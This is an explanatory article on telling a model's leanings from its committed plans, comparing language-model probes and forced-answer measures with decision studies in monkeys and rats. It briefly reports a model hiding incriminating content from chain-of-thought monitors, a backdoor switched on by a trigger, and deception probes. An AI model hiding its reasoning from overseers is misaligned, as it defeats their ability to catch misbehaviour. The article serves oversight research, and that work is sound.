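# Reading a learned system's intermediate plans before it acts on them

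## Option probabilities, committed plans and the tools for reading them

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Companies now connect these models to software tools, so that some of the text they write runs as commands, such as searching a folder, sending a message or deleting a file. Suppose a user asks such a model to free space on a disk. The model finds a large log file and writes a few lines about deleting it. It then lists the running programs, finds one that is still reading from the file, and compresses the file instead. An observer who looks inside the network halfway through with the right instruments may well find, correctly, that it represents deletion. The same finding would be correct in a run where the model goes on to delete the file, so the finding alone doesn't show whether the model is considering deletion or has decided on it.

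The observer needs to read both the system's option probabilities and its committed plan. The option probabilities are how strongly the system currently favours each available answer or action before it settles on one. The committed plan is the option that the system will carry out and that further processing no longer changes. Neither can be determined from behaviour alone. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. The turn may follow a comparison of two paths, a stored response to a familiar sight or a simple local rule, and all of these look the same from outside.

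Developers now supervise such models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and reading the network's internal state is one candidate.

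### How a model gets from tokens to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. One such computation is a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the pass runs through a stack of layers (a small model such as Qwen3-4B has 36). Each token position carries a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the step as follows, with some rescaling left out:

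h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the list after the attention output has been added. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP transforms each position separately. The numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Many concepts appear to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so that the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation and list counterexamples.

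A forward pass yields probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that if one restarts greedy decoding from the middle of a greedily written text, the model reproduces the rest. Because greedy decoding is deterministic, every restart ends in the same answer, even one from the very first token, so the matching answers are not evidence that the model settled early.

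Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. As the text grows, a preference can shift from token to token, as well as from layer to layer within one forward pass. The deliberation about the log file took place across tokens. Sion warns against treating progress through the layers as equivalent to the passage of time in a brain, and adds that a recording made before the output appears may still come after the network has effectively settled.

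### Readable information and used information

A probe is a small decoder that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. In the log file example, a researcher could record the activations at a chosen moment in a thousand runs, note whether the file survived each run, and fit a weight to each activation so that a high weighted sum predicts deletion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors its advanced models first with activation probes, then with reviewer models that examine the reasoning and tool use.

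An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, as input. The network has three internal units. The first holds i + j, the second holds k, and the third holds i + j + k. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 4 and 9, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly on every input, yet overwriting that unit with any other number would leave the output unchanged.

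Trained networks also show a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output, and it runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the positions that show the objects, but changing the activations there no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe recovers little, but swapping the activations flips the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers. It splits the activations into features and intervenes on groups of them, with random groups as controls. The results suggest that many of the features the probe relies on are good indicators of the behaviour but do not cause it.

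To find out what a network uses, a researcher therefore has to change something inside it, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, concluded in a critical review of the method. Barez and colleagues describe the main ways of doing so. One can remove the information, by subtracting from the activations h their component along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If behaviour degrades after researchers remove information from the network, that information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. The removal can also miss some of the information or damage something unrelated. In patching, researchers copy the relevant component from a run that has the property into a run that lacks it, and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations, at a chosen strength,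 and see how behaviour changes.

A probe can serve as an alarm without the intervention, as long as the correlation it relies on holds in the conditions where the alarm has to work. Barez and colleagues cite work on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. A linear probe built from question pairs unrelated to that behaviour separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 100% is perfect ranking. A claim that the network has a favoured option, and that this option steers what it does next, also requires the intervention.

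### The answer now and the answer later

Option probabilities need a definition that an observer can compute. They are usually defined as the probabilities a model gives to each answer when its reasoning is cut off partway and it must answer immediately. These probabilities are called the forced-answer distribution, or F. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) obtains F from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by inserting the marker that closes its reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer field, and letting the model produce a single token.

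Answers can run to more than one token and have more than one wording. Zhang and colleagues handle this by multiplying the token probabilities within each wording and adding up the wordings of each answer. If P(a) is the total for answer a, then

F(a) = P(a) / Σ_b P(b)

where the sum runs over all the answers on the list. The division has a side effect. Suppose that the wordings of "delete" total 0.06, the wordings of "keep" total 0.02, and the remaining 0.92 belongs to text that is no answer at all. F then puts 0.75 on deletion. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe the quantity as a projection onto specified answers in specified wordings, and decline to call it the model's belief.

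The outcome distribution, O, is estimated by letting the model continue from the same point many times, without intervention and with sampling switched on, and counting how often it reaches each final answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this kind of resampling because a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains of thought, and any single text is one draw from it. Estimating O takes far more compute than F, because it requires dozens or hundreds of full continuations, while F can take a single forward pass. The estimate of O also has sampling error.

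The two readings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. If stopped now, a model answers A with probability 0.80 and B with probability 0.20. When it continues freely from the same point 100 times, it ends in A 35 times and in B 65 times (the 95% margin on these shares is about nine points either way). Both readings are correct, because A is the better answer on the reasoning so far, but the remaining reasoning usually overturns it, perhaps because the model tends to check its work and the check often favours B. An observer who took the first reading, F, for the plan would predict A with 80% confidence and be wrong about two times in three.

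*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) derives how the two quantities relate when the only question is whether the answer is correct. (The paper calls the probability that the stop-now answer is correct the "commitment" and the probability that the final answer will be correct the "verdict". Neither is a committed plan in the sense used above.) An exact forecast of the final outcome already includes any foreseeable change, so its expected next value is its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The forced-answer probability, however, can drift in a predictable direction. The forced and final answers coincide when the reasoning ends, so the expected remaining change in F is O − F. The same argument applies to any single option. In the invented example, F is 0.80 and O is 0.35 for option A, so the forced-answer probability of A will fall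 by 45 percentage points on average before the end.

Zhou and colleagues also give the reverse of that example. Two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now helps in the first chain and hurts in the second, but the forecast of the final outcome is 50% for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

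How often F and O disagree depends on the task. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), where language models forecast events, the answer forced before any reasoning matched the most common free answer on 67% of the test questions, but on only 56% of a set from the first quarter of 2026. F and O seem to disagree less in mathematics, at least once the model's forced answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, held a correct forced answer to a mathematics problem, and ran four fresh continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

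### Two grades of commitment

Commitment requires that F and O agree: the option the model favours now must also be the one in which its continuations end. A high probability on one option in O is not enough. When a capable model is asked to multiply two six-digit numbers, almost every continuation may end in the right product, even those sampled before any of the working exists. The outcome is predictable because the question fixes it and the model is competent. The model need not yet have a plan to write that particular number, and if forced to answer at that point, it would probably get the product wrong.

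When they agree, and the answer no longer changes in ordinary continuation, the model has reached the weaker grade of commitment. (Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to define a formal commitment time, which they compute along a single text.) The stronger grade requires that the answer also stay the same when contrary evidence is inserted into the reasoning. In the disk example, a model may delete the file in all of 100 undisturbed continuations, yet hold back in most of them once a message appears that another program is using it. An overseer can use the undisturbed runs to predict what will happen if nobody steps in, and the runs with the message to judge whether a warning would help.

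Zhou and colleagues ran a test that comes close to the stronger grade. At 90 of their points, they inserted a sentence in the model's own voice that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer immediately, the model was correct in 32.2% of cases and repeated the planted answer in 64.4%. When allowed to continue, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the insertion. The stronger grade therefore has to rest on the answers the model reaches after continuing, because an answer forced right after the disturbance mostly reflects the last thing in the text.

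Even the 93.6% has more than one possible explanation. The model may have kept its answer, or it may have dropped it and worked it out again, which is possible in a mathematics problem but often not in a choice between two defensible actions. The planted sentence also gave no argument, and a real counterargument might be more effective. Macar and colleagues found that text inserted by researchers has small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, compared with sampling passages that the model itself produces. An answer that survives an artificial insertion is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it appears.

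### Equal confidence, different commitment

High confidence and finality usually arrive together, since both tend to grow as the reasoning nears its end, so it is easy to measure one and report it as the other. They differ in a second invented pair of cases. In one run the model is clearing out temporary files, and in the other it is dealing with the log file. In both, it would choose deletion with probability 0.90 if stopped now. Of 100 free continuations from each run, 97 delete the temporary files but only 55 delete the log file, because many of the latter go on to check which programs are running. A tool that measures only confidence would give 0.90 for both runs. Where a continuation ends in compression, deletion was a mid-guess, meaning an answer that the model would have given confidently if stopped then but later abandoned.

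To show that a decoder reads committed plans separately from option probabilities, a researcher therefore needs a matched-confidence test. The researcher collects many interruption points, computes F at each, and keeps those where the favoured option has about the same probability, say between 0.85 and 0.90. Letting the system continue freely from each point shows which preferences last. The researcher then tests whether the decoder can tell lasting preferences from temporary ones within that probability range. If it predicts finality well across all points but falls to chance within the range, it has only measured confidence again. The points should also be at similar stages of the reasoning, or the decoder may be reading mostly the position in the text.

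In a two-stage readout, an observer first reads which option the model favours, then applies a separate criterion or decoder to judge whether that choice is final. As far as is known, the term is not the name of a standard method. Neuroscientists who study decisions in animals also need to distinguish a leaning from a commitment. Passing the matched-confidence test would show that the activations carry information about finality beyond confidence, though only an intervention could show that the network uses it. Failing it would be less informative. As Sion argues for decoders of this kind in general, a failure limits only what one instrument can find in the cases where someone tried it, and the information may still be there in a form that the probe could not read.

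## What neural recordings show about deliberation and commitment

Neuroscientists have been trying to take the same two readings from animals for at least twenty years. An animal cannot report a half-formed preference, so they record its neurons' electrical pulses, called spikes, while it chooses between two responses. They then look for activity that predicts the response. In most of these experiments, the animal has to wait before it may move. During the wait, its preference can form, change and settle while its behaviour stays the same.

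### Accumulation and competition

One long-established account holds that the brain accumulates evidence up to a bound. In its standard form, the drift diffusion model, a single number z starts near zero. Evidence for the right-hand option pushes z up, evidence for the left-hand option pushes it down, and noise moves it either way. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, write one time step as

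z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + η, as long as −B < z(t) < B

where u is the new evidence, η is the noise and B is the height of the bound. Once z reaches B or −B it stays there, and later evidence no longer counts. With a bound of 10, an animal at z = 8 leans strongly to the right, but a run of evidence for the left can still turn it around. At 10 the decision is over. If the brain worked exactly like this, an observer who knew B could read both the leaning and the commitment from z alone.

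In the rival account, the brain prepares several possible movements in parallel, in the same areas that later control the chosen movement. These plans compete, and incoming information strengthens one at the expense of the others. The two accounts are compatible, since the competition may work by accumulating evidence. But an observer should expect to find a plan for each option early in a trial only if plans compete, because accumulation needs just a running balance between the options.

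### One plan or two

Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, found what we would expect if plans for different actions compete. They recorded from an area that helps prepare arm movements while a monkey saw two possible targets and did not yet know which was correct. Many neurons there have a preferred direction and fire most when the monkey is about to reach that way. With both targets on view, 43% of the task-related, directionally tuned cells fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Across the population, this produced two sustained signals, one for each target. When a cue then identified the correct target, the signal for that target grew and the other faded. The population's activity also predicted which target the monkey would choose, including on trials where it chose wrongly.

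Studies of this kind recorded through single electrodes and averaged over many trials to reduce noise, but averaging can make it look as if an animal held two plans at once when it only ever held one. Suppose a monkey plans a left reach on 60 trials and a right reach on 40, and never plans both. One neuron fires 30 spikes a second during a left plan and 10 during a right plan, and another does the reverse. Over the 100 trials, the first neuron averages 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 spikes a second and the second averages 18. Both averages are well above 10, so they look like a left plan and a slightly weaker right plan held together, although the monkey never held both on any trial. A researcher who records both neurons at the same time can tell the difference, because with single plans one neuron is always at 10 when the other is at 30.

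In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) used simulated data to test Cisek and Kalaska's control analysis against guessing. When the simulated monkey was equally likely to plan first for either target, the control correctly showed no sign of two plans. When it nearly always planned first for the same target and switched later if necessary, the control wrongly indicated two plans, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. With this bias, a neuron tuned to the favourite target is active on almost every trial, whichever target turns out to be correct, much as it would be if the monkey held both plans.

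Dekleva and colleagues recorded between 108 and 154 neurons at once in each session from two macaques. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of a screen for about a second and vanished briefly, and then one came back to mark the correct choice. The researchers used single-target trials to identify the pattern of population activity for a plan in each direction. They then measured how close the activity on two-target trials came to each pattern before the monkey knew the answer. Simulated double plans came close to both patterns at once in 84% of cases for one monkey and 87% for the other. The real activity did so in 6% and 3% of cases, compared with 3% and 1% on single-target trials. When the researchers averaged the same recordings in the older way, two plans appeared.

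The monkeys' early plan was for one target of a pair in about 75% of trials and for the other in about 25%. Each trial showed only one plan, though its strength varied. An observer therefore cannot assume that a 75% preference exists as a graded quantity at any one moment, even if it predicts behaviour over many trials.

The recordings also show that a plan can be decoded before it is final. The monkeys reached for the wrong target on 16% and 27% of the two-target trials. On some of these trials, the decoded plan was wrong from the start and stayed wrong despite the cue. On others, it switched to the correct target after the cue, then switched back when the signal to move arrived. A decoder reading taken between the two switches would have predicted a correct reach. Over 90% of the errors followed one of these two patterns, so the first plan influenced the final reach more than its brief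 replacement did.

Dekleva and colleagues leave open the possibility that the premotor cortex can hold two plans at once. Their task required no memorising and put little time pressure on the monkeys, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy than in earlier experiments. Double plans might also develop with long training. *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* suggests that the premotor cortex can hold more than one plan. In that study, premotor neurons for the direction a monkey did not choose were more active when the monkey was less certain about the correct direction. The primary motor cortex showed no such effect. The number of plans an animal holds at once may well depend on the task.

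### Reading a choice before the animal moves

Single-trial decoding can also show how often an animal changes its mind without any outward sign. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman and colleagues (2015) trained two monkeys to trace a path around barriers to one of two targets. A barrier blocked one target on forced-choice trials, while both targets were open and gave the same reward on free-choice trials. The decoder was a weighted sum of spike counts from 96 to 196 units. The researchers fitted its weights only on forced choices, where they knew which target the monkey had to be planning for. The decoder's readout 200 milliseconds before the movement was correct on 99% and 94% of forced choices for the two monkeys. On free choices, it was correct on 96% and 88% in the larger datasets and on 80% in two smaller ones.

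On 13% of free-choice trials, the decoded choice first pointed clearly to one target and then swung to the other, although nothing on the screen had changed. The same criterion picked out 2% of forced-choice trials, a rough estimate of how often noise alone produces a swing. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* similarly reports that the firing of frontal neurons followed flips in the animal's provisional decision, with the timing of the flips inferred from a model of its behaviour.

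A swing in the decoded choice is informative only if the early reading reflected a real preference. Kaufman and colleagues could check this because the signal to move came after a random delay of up to a second, so the monkeys never knew when they would have to act. A trial with a short delay is therefore similar to forcing a language model to answer early. On these trials, the decoder's accuracy levelled off about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the maze appeared. As another check, a barrier closed one target at about the time of the signal to move. One monkey started moving 68 milliseconds later when its decoded plan had pointed to the target that closed than when it had pointed to the one that stayed open. For the other monkey, the difference was 24 milliseconds and not statistically significant.

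The decoded choice did not account for every delay. Sometimes a second target became available at the last moment and the monkey ignored it. In one dataset, the monkey typically started 21 milliseconds later on these trials than on ordinary forced choices, but the decoded choice stayed steady even on the slowest of them. Choosing a target and deciding whether to start moving therefore seem to be partly separate, and a decoder trained on the target can miss a change in the decision to move. The recordings also don't show whether the motor areas make the decision or reflect one made elsewhere in the brain.

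In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) checked their decoder's predictions while the experiment was running. Monkeys watched dots moving left and right while a computer decoded the favoured direction from the motor cortex. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading* (2018), an account by members of the team, the system could predict the choice within 25 milliseconds and then prompt the animal to report it. The size of the decoded value gave the decoder's confidence in log odds, so a value of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. In a talk of the same title as the paper, Peixoto and Verhein (2021) describe using this signal to control how long the dots stayed on the screen.

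With such a setup, a researcher can stop trials when the decoded preference reaches a chosen strength and count how often the animal makes the predicted choice. This directly tests option probabilities. To test commitment as well, the researcher would have to let other trials with the same decoded value continue, as in the matched-confidence test.

The same kind of loop can trigger an intervention. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* provides a proof of principle in mice that use their whiskers to tell a smooth texture from a rough one. Live recordings of the neural population guide a light beam that stimulates chosen neurons. The aim is to stimulate them when the activity for the correct choice is missing and an error looks imminent, and to test whether this improves the animal's performance.

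### Separate areas and separate directions

The decoders described so far show which option is ahead. Evidence that an option has been selected would have to come from activity that is absent while the options are still open. *Different Representations of Potential and Selected Motor Plans by Distinct Parietal Areas* (Cui and Andersen, 2011) reports such activity in one brain area. Monkeys saw where a target was but did not yet know whether to look at it or reach for it. After 600 milliseconds, they either received an instruction or chose for themselves. The researchers recorded 91 neurons in the parietal reach region and 54 in the neighbouring area 5d, from two monkeys in each case.

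Neurons in the parietal reach region responded strongly to the target while both movements were still possible, but stayed active only if the monkey then reached. Activity in area 5d stayed near its resting level until an instruction or the monkey's own choice had selected the reach. Activity in area 5d thus indicates that a reach has been selected, whereas early activity in the parietal reach region could precede either movement.

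These results are averages, so the early response in the parietal reach region could mix trials with a reach plan and trials without one. Averaging has a harder time explaining why area 5d showed no early response. If the monkeys had already planned a reach on half of the trials, average activity there should have risen too, unless it dropped by the same amount on the other half. On free-choice trials, both areas did show a slight early bias, which Cui and Andersen attribute to the monkeys' recent rewards. They also expect choices between two locations to be less serial than choices between eye and arm. The task gave the monkeys no reason to reconsider after selecting a plan, so the experiment shows which plan they had selected but not whether it was final.

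Researchers can also read two properties from the same neurons. If a researcher records 30 neurons, their firing rates at any moment form a point in a 30-dimensional space, just as the activations of a network layer form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. When the two properties correspond to perpendicular directions in that space, the activity can move along one direction without changing the reading along the other.

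In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, Charlton and Goris (2024) used this idea to separate a judgement from the movement used to report it. Two macaques judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, and answered by looking at whichever of two targets had the matching tilt. The targets changed sides at random, so the same judgement could require an eye movement to the left or the right. The researchers recorded 363 units in one monkey and 126 in the other, and decoded the judgement and the eye movement separately.

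The judgement signal began to rise within 150 milliseconds of the pattern's appearance. It started before the movement signal in 55 of 64 averaged trajectories for one monkey and 33 of 52 for the other. It grew with the strength of the evidence and depended on what the monkey had learned to expect, while the movement signal was much the same regardless of the evidence. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because Charlton and Goris designed the task to produce a right angle as long as the monkeys' choices were balanced.

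The order of the two signals is also less certain than it looks. Single trials were too noisy to follow, and Charlton and Goris point out that averaging across trials can make the signals appear to overlap when they don't in any single trial. A model in which the judgement and the movement plan develop together fitted better than the sequential model in 8 of 13 datasets for one monkey, but in only 1 of 16 for the other.

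*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate neural signal for the switch from deliberation to commitment. Two monkeys watched 15 tokens jump, one every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to either of two targets, and had to guess which target would end up with more. They could wait for more tokens or answer early to save time. The team recorded 736 neurons in five brain regions and analyzed 637 of them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most.

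The strongest component (31.6% of the variance) changed as the monkeys went from deliberating to acting, in nearly the same way for both targets. The second (25.5%) followed the evidence from the tokens until the monkey committed, with a correlation of 0.92, and afterwards reflected only which target the monkey had chosen. Two more components (13.4% and 9.7%) reflected the growing urgency to decide. This comes close to a two-stage readout, with one component for the favoured option and another for whether deliberation is over. The components' match with the evidence, the urgency and the switch to acting is more informative than the right angles between them, which principal component analysis always produces. In artificial datasets that kept only basic features of the recordings, such as the neurons' tuning, the best match with the evidence averaged 0.53.

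Urgency can also explain why the same leaning leads an animal to commit on one occasion but keep deliberating on another. In the model that Thura and colleagues use, an animal commits when the evidence multiplied by the urgency reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the evidence for the right-hand target is 0.3. At an urgency of 2, the product is 0.6 and the animal keeps deliberating. At an urgency of 4, the product is 1.2 and the animal commits. A decoder that measured only the evidence would give the same reading in both cases.

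However, Thura and colleagues estimated the moment of commitment rather than observing it on each trial. They placed it 280 milliseconds before the movement, based on the monkeys' reaction times in a simpler task. The analysis also uses averages aligned on the movement, so part of the apparent switch may be preparation to move.

### The point after which evidence stops counting

Commitment implies that new evidence no longer changes the choice. Luo and colleagues tested this in rats. Each of 12 rats kept its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right played random clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. The rat earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. Probes recorded an average of 318 neurons per session across six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Because the clicks are brief, the researchers could compare how neural activity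 changes in response to a click with how it changes between clicks.

They began with a flexible model that makes no assumption about a bound:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + η

Here z is the state of the decision, which may have several dimensions, u represents the clicks, and η is noise. F(z, 0) is how the state changes when there is no click, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the change a click adds. Two dimensions were enough to describe the recordings well. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in the state. Later, the state changed mainly by itself, in a direction largely perpendicular to the earlier one. Luo and colleagues proposed that this turn is the moment of commitment.

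To find when the turn happened on each trial, they built a simpler model, in which z is again a single number that accumulates evidence until it reaches B or −B. Each neuron has one weight that links its firing to z before the bound is reached and another afterwards, and all the neurons switch weights at the same moment. The model fitted the recordings better than one with fixed weights in the vast majority of sessions. The standard drift diffusion model doesn't include this switch, which matters for decoding because a decoder fitted only to activity from before the commitment would have the wrong weights after it. An observer can also look for the switch as a sign of commitment.

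For every hundredth of a second, the model then computes the probability that z has already reached a bound, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's final choice. The inferred commitment time is when this probability exceeds 0.8. The method found a commitment time in about 35% of trials. These times varied widely and were not tied to the start of the clicks or to the movement, which sometimes came a second or more after commitment.

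For the behavioural test, Luo and colleagues aligned the trials to the inferred commitment time and used logistic regression to estimate how much the clicks at each moment had influenced the choice. They included only the 9,397 of 55,057 trials with at least 0.2 seconds of sound both before and after that time. Clicks influenced the choice until the inferred commitment time, when their influence fell abruptly to zero. This drop is hidden when the trials are aligned to the start of the sound, because commitment comes at a different time on each trial and averaging produces a smooth curve. Rats were also less accurate on trials without a detectable commitment, as the model predicts.

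The test may be circular. The model assumes that clicks after the bound have no effect, and it uses both the clicks and the final choice to estimate the time of commitment. If a rat turned right despite a late burst of clicks on the left, the model would tend to place the commitment before that burst, and this alone could create part of the drop. Two findings suggest that circularity isn't the whole explanation. The spikes narrowed the estimate far more than the clicks and the choice could on their own. The flexible model, which had no access to the rats' choices, also showed that clicks lose most of their effect on neural activity late in the trial. Estimating the commitment from only the spikes up to the present, then playing new clicks on command, would settle the question. It would also let an observer run the method live, which is impossible as long as it needs the final choice.

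In the remaining two thirds of trials, the rat may not have committed before the sound ended, or the method may have missed the commitment. Even if the clicks had no influence on average, something else could have changed the rat's mind. The clicks were small, familiar pieces of evidence, and a larger surprise might still have had an effect. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, studied people who reached for a target with unevenly distributed rewards while a device pushed on their arm. According to the paper's full title, changes of mind after a movement has begun depend on the state of the motor system. Some of the monkeys in the barrier task also reversed direction mid-reach, so even a visible movement doesn't guarantee that a choice is final.

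In the rat experiment, the inferred commitment also came well after movement-related activity had begun. Luo and colleagues found, as others had before them, that preparation for a movement often begins before the first click because of biases left over from earlier trials. A decoder could therefore detect a plan to turn left while every click could still change it.

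## Measuring commitment from a language model's own answers

An experimenter can interrupt an animal's trial only once, because the animal then makes its choice. With a language model, researchers can copy the text at any point, have the model answer immediately from one copy, and let it continue independently from another. This lets them measure the probability of each option and look for commitment without training a decoder.

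### When the forced answer stops changing

Zhang and colleagues compute the forced-answer distribution, F, at every token of a short text, then find the point from which the favoured answer stays the same. The score of an answer, S(a), is the logarithm of P(a), the total probability of all its wordings y:

S(a) = log P(a) = log Σ_y p(y | text so far)

If the only answers are yes and no, the difference between their scores contains everything in F:

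δ = S(yes) − S(no)

F(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ))

At δ = 0 the two answers are equally probable. At δ = 2 the combined probability of the wordings of "yes" is e² ≈ 7.4 times that of the wordings of "no", so F(yes) is 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. At δ = −2, F(no) is about 0.88.

Three further quantities turn δ into a measure of time. Answer onset is the first token at which a program that scans the text can identify the answer. Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the favoured answer is the final one, δ is at least 2 in size, and the favoured answer never changes again before onset. Lead is the number of tokens between the two:

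lead = answer onset − commitment time

The margin of 2 has to hold only at the commitment time. Afterwards δ may shrink, as long as it doesn't change sign. Because the definition refers to the final answer, an observer can apply it only after the model has finished, as with the commitment times that Luo and colleagues inferred in rats.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which filled in short templates by greedy decoding. In the basic task, it had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It wrote two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no, each on its own line. Two variants changed the prompt or the answer words, and in a fourth task the model had to decide whether one sum was larger than another.

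Restarting greedy decoding at each token would not show when the preference formed, because every restart ends in the same verdict. δ avoids this problem because it also counts the probability of the verdict the model doesn't write. That probability can be high early on and negligible later, even though the text is fixed.

| Task | Runs | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead in a stricter repeat |
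|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, new prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, new answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 (correct runs) | 13.7 |

In every task, the favoured answer settled before the verdict appeared, by 17 to 31 tokens on average. Raising the margin from 2 to 8 (a confidence above 99.9%) still left mean leads of 14 to 21 tokens. δ also followed the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was right. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of those, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict, and in the other two it never met the criterion.

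These leads overstate how hidden the decision was. The program registers an answer only at the verdict, but the line above it already contains "even" or "odd", so a human reader would know the answer several tokens earlier. The median lead in the parity tasks is also only 9 or 10 tokens. In the repeat with tighter control of the output format, the mean lead in these tasks fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, which may be little more than the length of the label in front of the verdict.

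Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that an observer could use live, which declares commitment as soon as the absolute value of δ is at least 2 and its sign has stayed the same over the last three tokens. In the parity tasks, the rule fired almost at the first token, before the model had added anything, and the declared answer matched the final one in only 51% or 52% of runs. The model's forced answer was therefore confident from the start but no better than chance. The favoured answer then changed between two and seven times on average, depending on the task. If the first guess happened to be right and never changed, the run would count as having a very long lead, which may be why the means are so far above the medians. In the comparison task, the same rule was right in 95% of runs, perhaps because the model can often tell roughly from the question which sum is larger.

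Rules tuned on some runs and tested on others matched the final answer in 89% to 100% of test runs. But each rule also required the model to have completed a minimum share of the text, which ranged from 35% to 75% across the rules. An observer can set such a minimum when every response has the same five lines, but not when the length of the reasoning is unknown.

F also depends on which wordings the researcher lists. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare answer words instead of the full verdict line, the two versions of δ correlated at 0.99 or higher, but in one task they put different answers ahead at 11% of the points.

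### The largest jump in longer reasoning

Most reasoning is much longer than five lines and follows no template. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied the chains of thought of three open-weight models solving problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, closed the reasoning, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete the answer greedily. They compared this forced answer with the one the model gave after its full chain of thought, regardless of which was correct.

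The confidence after sentence i, p_i, is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. (An appendix describes it instead as the probability of the final answer's first token, which gives a different number at any step where the model favours another answer.) The researchers set a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p_0, and the confidence after all n sentences, p_n:

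τ = p_0 + ½ (p_n − p_0)

If p_0 is 0.2 and p_n is 0.9, then τ is 0.55. A step with a confidence of τ or less counts as a no-guess. A step above τ is a final-guess if its forced answer matches the final answer and a mid-guess if it doesn't.

When gpt-oss-20b worked on 500 mathematics problems, its confidence at most steps was close to either its starting level or its final level. In the median chain of reasoning, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9, from 3,119 chains). Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problem set.

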